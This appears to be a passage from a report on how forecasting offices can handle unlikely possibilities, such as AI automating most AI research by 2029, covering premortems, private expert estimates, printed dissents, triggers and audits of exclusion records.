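When the participants listed their thoughts afterwards, those who had faced a devil's advocate had mostly come up with more support for their original view. In a later experiment, a genuine dissenter also helped people find good solutions more than a devil's advocate did. Nemeth explained in *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* (Behavioral Scientist) that real disagreement stimulates people's own thinking, and that even a dissenter who is wrong makes others freer to question a majority.

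Role-play can help. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro had 25 groups work on a complex planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions than groups that used dialectical inquiry, another formal method of introducing dissent, but took longer. An office that already employs somebody who believes in rapid automation should ask that person to make the case for it.

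In a premortem, team members imagine that their plan has failed and write down why. Part of the method's reputation comes from a misquotation. In *The premortem*, Collins traces the misquotation to a 1989 experiment in which people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30 percent more reasons for it. Nobody checked whether the reasons were good, but in 2007 Gary Klein, who popularised premortems, wrote that imagining the event improved people's ability to "correctly identify" reasons by 30 percent.

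The most relevant test compared premortems with brainstorming. Teams of four to six experienced programme managers and engineers, 101 people in all, had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to fit a new fuse to a torpedo. A panel scored the results without knowing which method each team had used. The premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and were better at finding serious risks that people had missed in the real project the exercise was based on.

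Other results are weaker. In *Improving Planning*, a premortem produced more reasons for failure than imagining the worst case in an experiment with 82 people, but not in one with 72. *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) found that a premortem lowered students' confidence in a plan, and that working alone or in groups made no difference. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports four studies with 2,345 people, on subjects from basketball predictions to health goals. Premortems reduced confidence but made people more likely to blame possible failures on things outside their control, such as bad luck. They did not lead people to do more to improve their results.

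The office could still use a premortem to look for mechanisms, asking the experts to imagine that it is 2029, AI is doing most AI research, and the report never mentioned this possibility. It should collect their probability estimates first, because Fischhoff's students gave an outcome a higher probability after reading that it had happened, and vividly imagining an outcome may have a similar effect.

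US law has required intelligence agencies to use structured analytic techniques since 2004. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2017) found that the agencies had made little effort to learn whether the techniques work. In a limited sample of intelligence reports, the minority that used the techniques covered a broader range of outcomes. This is encouraging, but analysts who already think broadly may be more likely to choose them.

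The analysis of competing hypotheses, one of the best-known techniques, did badly in a proper test. Analysts list possible explanations and pieces of evidence in a table, and rate how well each piece fits each explanation, from −2 to 2. They then add up only the negative ratings. An explanation that four pieces of evidence strongly support and one strongly contradicts scores −2. It ranks below an explanation that one piece weakly supports and one weakly contradicts, which scores −1. A vague possibility, such as AI becoming hard to control at some unspecified time, could rank highly simply because so little evidence contradicts it.

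Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, randomly assigned 50 British analysts either to use this method or to work as they liked. The analysts used 12 clues to estimate the probability that a fictional detainee belonged to each of four tribes. Their average error was 26 percentage points with the method and 21 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The method helped analysts recognise which clues were useful but did not improve their estimates. These analysts had little experience, and their puzzle, unlike a forecast about AI, had a calculable answer. Still, the result is no reason for an office to rely on the worksheet.

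### Fix the rule for inclusion before drafting

An office should decide what qualifies for its report before it knows which possibilities its rule will admit. A workable rule is to include a possibility if an expert can describe how it could come about and its probability plausibly exceeds at least one named reader's threshold for preparing. Suppose a government testing institute would have to spend $20 million on extra staff to be ready for automated AI research, and being ready would avoid $1 billion in losses. Its threshold is then 2 percent. These figures, like all those for this office and its experts, are invented.

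The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, stated its rules for building a set of AI scenarios between August 2024 and April 2025. It began with 25 factors that could change major policy decisions and kept the nine that were most causally independent of one another. One was automated AI research, which it defined as AI agents able to speed up the whole research process at least threefold, even if nobody uses them to do so.

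The definition matters as much as the rule. In a survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median expert expected machines that outperform people at every task by 2047, but full automation of labour only by 2116. "Most AI research" is also ambiguous, because AI already writes most of the code at leading developers while people choose what to try. The office therefore defines the possibility this way: by 31 December 2029, AI systems choose, run and interpret experiments that use more than half of a leading developer's research computing power, without a person steering them. An outside evaluator with access to the developer's records could check this. The definition uses computing power rather than the number of experiments so that thousands of trivial experiments can't decide the result.

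Fixing the rule early takes a few meetings and makes it harder for a manager to invent a stricter standard for an unwelcome idea, but no experiment has tested whether it keeps more possibilities in a report. People may also apply the same rule differently. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* reports two controlled experiments that found limits on how reliably people could apply the US agencies' written standards for analysis. The office can have two people apply its rule separately and include a possibility for further work if either thinks it qualifies.

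### Collect judgments privately

Each expert then writes down a probability and the reasons for it before any meeting. This preserves facts that only one person knows, which groups tend to neglect, and reduces random error. In the tribes experiment, Mandel and colleagues corrected the analysts' probabilities to add up to 100 percent and then averaged them. The average error fell by 61 percent, from 23 percentage points to 9.

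Most of the gain from averaging came from combining just two or three analysts, but a panel that small would often miss a minority view. If one expert in ten holds a view, a random panel of three will miss it 73 percent of the time, and a panel of 20 will miss it 12 percent of the time. Paying 20 experts for eight hours each at $100 an hour, as in the Chicago Fed survey, would cost $16,000.

The correction was necessary because analysts gave the four tribes probabilities that added up to 154 percent on average, or 177 percent if they had used the worksheet. A panel of AI experts could easily make the same mistake. Suppose an expert considers four possible roles for AI in AI research in 2029: smaller than now, about the same, larger but less than half, or more than half. If she answers 30, 40, 30 and 20 percent, her total is 120. Mandel and colleagues' method would subtract 5 points from each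 answer, leaving 25, 35, 25 and 15.

This method can erase unlikely outcomes. If she had answered 3 percent for the last outcome, with the same total, the method would have cut it to zero. Dividing every answer by 1.2 would have left it at 2.5 percent, still above the testing institute's threshold. An office that wants to keep unlikely possibilities should divide instead, or ask her to correct her answers.

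Private answers are not independent if the experts all relied on the same paper. The written reasons help reveal this, and they also show whether an expert misread the question, as some members of the LEAP panel may have done.

### Report the spread and put the tail in the summary

Suppose the office's 20 experts have answered. Fourteen give probabilities between 5 and 20 percent, and six give between 35 and 70 percent. The median is 12 percent and the mean is 22 percent. All 20 answers are above the testing institute's threshold of 2 percent, so the institute can act without knowing who is right. A ministry with a threshold of 20 percent would act on the mean but not on the median, so it would need to know why the experts disagree.

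In RAND's 2026 review of forecasts of artificial general intelligence, Sarma and colleagues argue that "structured disagreement matters more than consensus". They mean that decision-makers should be able to see whether experts differ about facts, theories or values. They describe three views of AI's effect on AI research. Some experts expect AI to speed up its own development gradually, with visible effects at each stage. Others expect a feedback loop that compresses years of progress into months or weeks, perhaps inside a laboratory before outsiders notice. The rest expect bottlenecks in hardware, data or ideas to limit the pace, no matter how much of the work AI does.

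This helps readers decide what evidence to look for. If progress slows whenever computing power is short, even as AI does more of the work, that supports the third group. Two experts could also agree on all of this and still disagree about how much a government should spend on preparing, because experiments can't settle a difference in values.

Sarma and colleagues argue for structured disagreement but don't test whether it leads to better decisions. They used AI models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to draft most of their text. People directed and checked the work, but those models could share blind spots about their makers' technology. Their pessimism about forecasting track records is well supported, however. They cite an analysis of 95 predictions about the arrival of advanced AI, in which experts' forecasts looked no different from non-experts'. An office therefore has little basis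 for leaving out a minority view on the grounds that the majority has better credentials.

The spread of expert answers should appear in the summary as well as the body, for the same reason that the IPCC's chart now has a separate line for rapid ice loss. One sentence is enough: "Our experts give a 22 percent chance on average that AI will be doing most AI research by the end of 2029, with answers from 5 to 70 percent." It would take up about two lines of the most contested page in the report. Managers will be tempted to cut the range and keep the average, so the office should agree beforehand to leave the sentence out entirely if it can't be printed in full.

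### Add conditions and triggers

A probability alone doesn't show a reader how to respond to news. The office could ask its experts how their answers would change if an outside evaluator found, by the end of 2027, that AI systems complete four-week software projects 80 percent of the time. METR measured 3.1 hours at that success rate in May 2026. Four working weeks are 160 hours, so getting there takes

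log₂(160/3.1) ≈ 5.7 doublings.

At one doubling every 4.6 months, this would take about 26 months, until July 2028. Meeting the condition by the end of 2027 would therefore mean that progress had sped up.

Suppose that on average the experts give this a 30 percent chance. If it happens, they give automated research a 50 percent chance, and if it does not, 10 percent. The office can check that these answers fit the overall figure:

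0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 10% = 22%.

If the numbers had not matched, somebody would have had to think again before publication.

Sarma and colleagues also want forecasts that are conditional on decisions, so the office asks for a second estimate that assumes developers agree to keep a person in charge of every large experiment. An official can then compare the first estimate, 22 percent, with the second, 9 percent, and consider the drawbacks of such an agreement.

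A trigger is an observable event that prompts the office to reassess its forecast. Sarma and colleagues suggest two for forecasts that assume a slow path to advanced AI: AI systems completing multiweek software projects by themselves, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. The second would be useless as a warning here because it is almost the same as the event the office needs to be warned about. The office needs earlier signs, such as a fall in the share of code changes that people steer, which Google DeepMind put at about 88 percent in October 2026.

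Because automation does not always speed up progress, the office should watch both how much of the work AI does and how fast the models improve. Developers hold most of this information, including how many experiments AI agents run and how often they fail. Competition discourages each developer from publishing it first. Sarma and colleagues propose standard measurements that developers could share confidentially with regulators or trusted evaluators.

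They also warn against having triggers set off an automatic response. AI has already passed professional examinations and beaten tests that their designers expected to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. The right threshold is hard to choose in advance, and people dispute what it means when AI crosses it. It is easier for the office to keep a modest commitment to review the entry within 30 days of a trigger occurring and publish the result, even if the review changes nothing.

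### Print dissents under their authors' names

The office knows from the private answers that six people really disagree, so it has no need to appoint a devil's advocate. It can invite them to write a dissent of up to 100 words and print it inside the entry, where readers will see it beside the main figure. Other people may point out factual errors but may not edit the argument.

A printed dissent can prompt action, as the CIA's did in 1989, or make little difference, as the one on Iraq's aluminium tubes did in 2002. Putting the dissenters' probability next to the majority's makes their view harder to miss than a paragraph of reservations does.

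Having to sign a dissent also discourages people who fear for their jobs. The office can let a department sign in place of a person, which protects junior staff but gives their superiors a veto. It should therefore report the full spread of private answers even if nobody agrees to sign. Dissents take time, and an office with a fixed publication date may be tempted to skip them, so it should invite them when it sends out the first draft.

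### The finished entry

Here is what the office could publish in place of its vague sentence. All the figures, targets and opinions in it are invented.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Possibility | By 31 December 2029, AI systems choose, run and interpret, without a person steering them, experiments that use more than half of a leading developer's research computing power |
| Probability | 22 percent on average, with a median of 12 percent, from 20 experts who answered privately in November 2026 |
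| Range | Fourteen experts gave 5 to 20 percent, and six gave 35 to 70 percent |
| Main reason for disagreement | Whether shortages of computing power will slow research even if AI does most of the thinking |
| Minority view, signed by the six | "AI agents already choose good experiments on small problems. We see no reason why larger ones should take longer than three years." |
| Conditions | 50 percent if AI completes four-week software projects 80 percent of the time by the end of 2027, and 10 percent if not |
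| Effect of a policy | 9 percent if developers agree to keep a person in charge of every large experiment |
| Triggers that may raise the estimate | People steer fewer than half of code changes at two developers, or models at two developers improve at three times their 2024 rate for six months |
| Trigger that may lower it | People still steer more than 80 percent of code changes at every leading developer at the end of 2027 |
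| Who should consider preparing now | Any reader with a threshold below 5 percent, whichever expert is right |
| Next review | 1 June 2027, or within 30 days of a trigger |

The entry takes up most of a page, whereas the vague sentence took two lines. It is due for review in six months because, as Sarma and colleagues argue, annual assessments will be too slow if the most important capabilities arrive in the late 2020s.

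### Keep an exclusion record and publish it

An exclusion record lists each possibility that the authors considered and left out, with their reason and the probability they gave it at the time. Each entry takes one line. The office should write the entry on the day of the decision, because people who know how events turned out cannot reliably remember what they used to think.

The Centre for Future Generations has published something close to this. Beside its nine chosen factors, it lists those it dropped, with a definition and a reason for each. One was a "discontinuous take-off", in which a developer goes from half-automated research to superintelligence in less than a month. The Centre dropped it because it would mostly raise the chance of misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its developers did not intend. Readers may find this a weak reason for leaving out such a large event, but they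 can dispute it because it is published.

The Centre explained that it also left out a future in which powerful AI models are freely available and nobody misuses them on a large scale, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. Without that explanation, readers might have concluded that the Centre thought large-scale misuse was inevitable.

This record gives no probabilities, so nobody can later check whether the authors judged the dropped factors well. It also lists only 13 dropped factors, although cutting 25 to nine means 16 were dropped. An office can avoid this kind of discrepancy by numbering possibilities as people propose them.

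Part of the record for the example report might look like this, again with invented figures.

| No. | Possibility, by the end of 2029 | Mean probability | Reason for leaving it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | A developer goes from half-automated research to superintelligence in under a month | 1% | Below every named reader's threshold |
| 12 | The main AI powers ban training above a fixed size | 5% | Would not change what the report's readers should do now |
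| 19 | A conflict over Taiwan halts the supply of advanced chips for a year | 5% | Another government report covers it |

An office should review entries like number 7 most often, because their probability depends heavily on whether AI automates most research.

Publishing the record immediately lets outsiders challenge the reasons while the forecast can still change. But it may make authors less candid, since newspapers can mock even the ideas they rejected, and some entries may rely on secret information. A delay reduces these problems, but it must be shorter than the forecast's horizon, because a record of what might happen within three years is no use if it comes out after ten. A reasonable compromise is to publish the numbers, dates and categories of reason immediately, give a full copy to an independent auditor, and release the rest after a year or two.

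Even an unpublished record helps an institution learn. Gustafson, in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, values structured assessments partly because they leave a record that reviewers can follow later, as they do in formal reviews at Britain's Cabinet Office.

### How to audit the record

Suppose that an office has left out 40 possibilities over several years, that it gave each a probability of 5 percent, and that they are independent of one another. If the probabilities were right, it should expect

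40 × 0.05 = 2

of them to happen. The chance that none happens is 0.95^40, or about 13 percent, so the chance of at least one surprise is 87 percent. A critic who finds one excluded possibility that came true has therefore found what a good forecaster's record would usually contain.

If the office's 5 percent probabilities were right, six or more surprises would occur only about 1.4 percent of the time, so an auditor who saw that many would have good reason to think the office had set its probabilities too low. Fewer than six surprises would be much weaker evidence that the probabilities were high enough. If the true probabilities were 15 percent, three times what the office had written, six or more surprises would occur only 57 percent of the time, and the office would still pass the other 43 percent.

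The test becomes weaker again if the possibilities depend on one another. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that AI automates most AI research, which would speed up everything from drug design to cyberattacks. Each of the 40 possibilities has a 32 percent chance of happening if AI research is automated and a 2 percent chance if it isn't. The average probability is still 5 percent (0.1 × 32 + 0.9 × 2 = 5), but the possibilities are now more likely to happen together.

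| Number of the 40 that happen | Chance if they are independent | Chance if they share this cause |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 87% | 60% |
| At least 4 | 14% | 11% |
| At least 6 | 1.4% | 10% |

If the entries share a cause, an office that judged every probability correctly would still have six or more surprises one time in ten. An auditor should therefore group the entries by cause before counting, and treat six surprises that follow from one AI breakthrough as a single large surprise. For AI reports this may leave only a few independent entries, so an auditor may have to pool records from several institutions and subjects.

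Authors could also cheat by padding the record with another 40 possibilities that have almost no chance of happening and labeling them 5 percent too. Six surprises out of 80 would then look unremarkable, since six or more would occur by chance 21 percent of the time. The auditor can guard against this by having outsiders estimate a random sample of entries without seeing the office's figures.

Counting surprises can test whether an office's probabilities were accurate, but not whether it was right to leave a possibility out. An office could correctly give a possibility a 5 percent chance and still be wrong to exclude it, if readers would have prepared for it at 2 percent. For each entry, the auditor should also check whether the office applied the rule it had set beforehand.

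### Quotations out of context and endless entries

Some officials will object that a newspaper will quote the entry as "Government expects AI to take over research by 2029". *AI 2027* had this problem. On the AI Futures Project blog, a reader accused Daniel Kokotajlo of telling everyone that there were a year or two left. Kokotajlo replied that his median had been 2028, and recalled Eli Lifland's as 2030 or 2032. The reader answered that 2027 had still become the group's claim to fame, and suggested a tracker on the front page to show how the forecast changed.

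The office can learn from both of them. It should keep dates out of titles, put the probability and the date in the same sentence, and keep the current estimate on a public page. A hostile editor can still quote only part of the sentence, but the office can then quote the rest. If the report says only that something "cannot be excluded", anybody can turn that into "officials fear", and the office has no number with which to correct them.

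A more serious worry is that readers will understand the entry and react badly. Forecasts can change what they predict, as Sarma and colleagues point out. Moore's law began as an observation about chips and became a target that the industry planned around. An official statement that AI may soon automate AI research could likewise encourage governments and investors to race to achieve it. This is a reason to include the effect of possible policies in the entry, and in rare cases to warn people privately. But developers already discuss the possibility in public, so leaving it out of a government report would do little to slow them.

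The other objection is that a rule this generous will fill the report with remote dangers. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that fear of catastrophe can justify almost any amount of precaution, leaving less money for present problems. Limiting the number of entries helps. The Centre for Future Generations expected about ten scenarios to cover the range without overwhelming readers, but left room for more if they were really different. An office could rank the candidates by the loss avoided per unit of spending, print the top ten, and put the rest in the exclusion record.

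It also has to keep drafters from inflating a possibility's probability by splitting it into several entries. Mandel and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which students estimated the probability of terrorist attacks by al-Qaeda and by others separately. Those estimates added up to 2.4 times the estimate for terrorism as a whole. Drafters could inflate the probability of automated AI research in the same way, with separate entries for an American company, a Chinese company and a government laboratory getting there first. The office should ask for the probability of the whole possibility first, then divide those 22 percentage points among the three entries.
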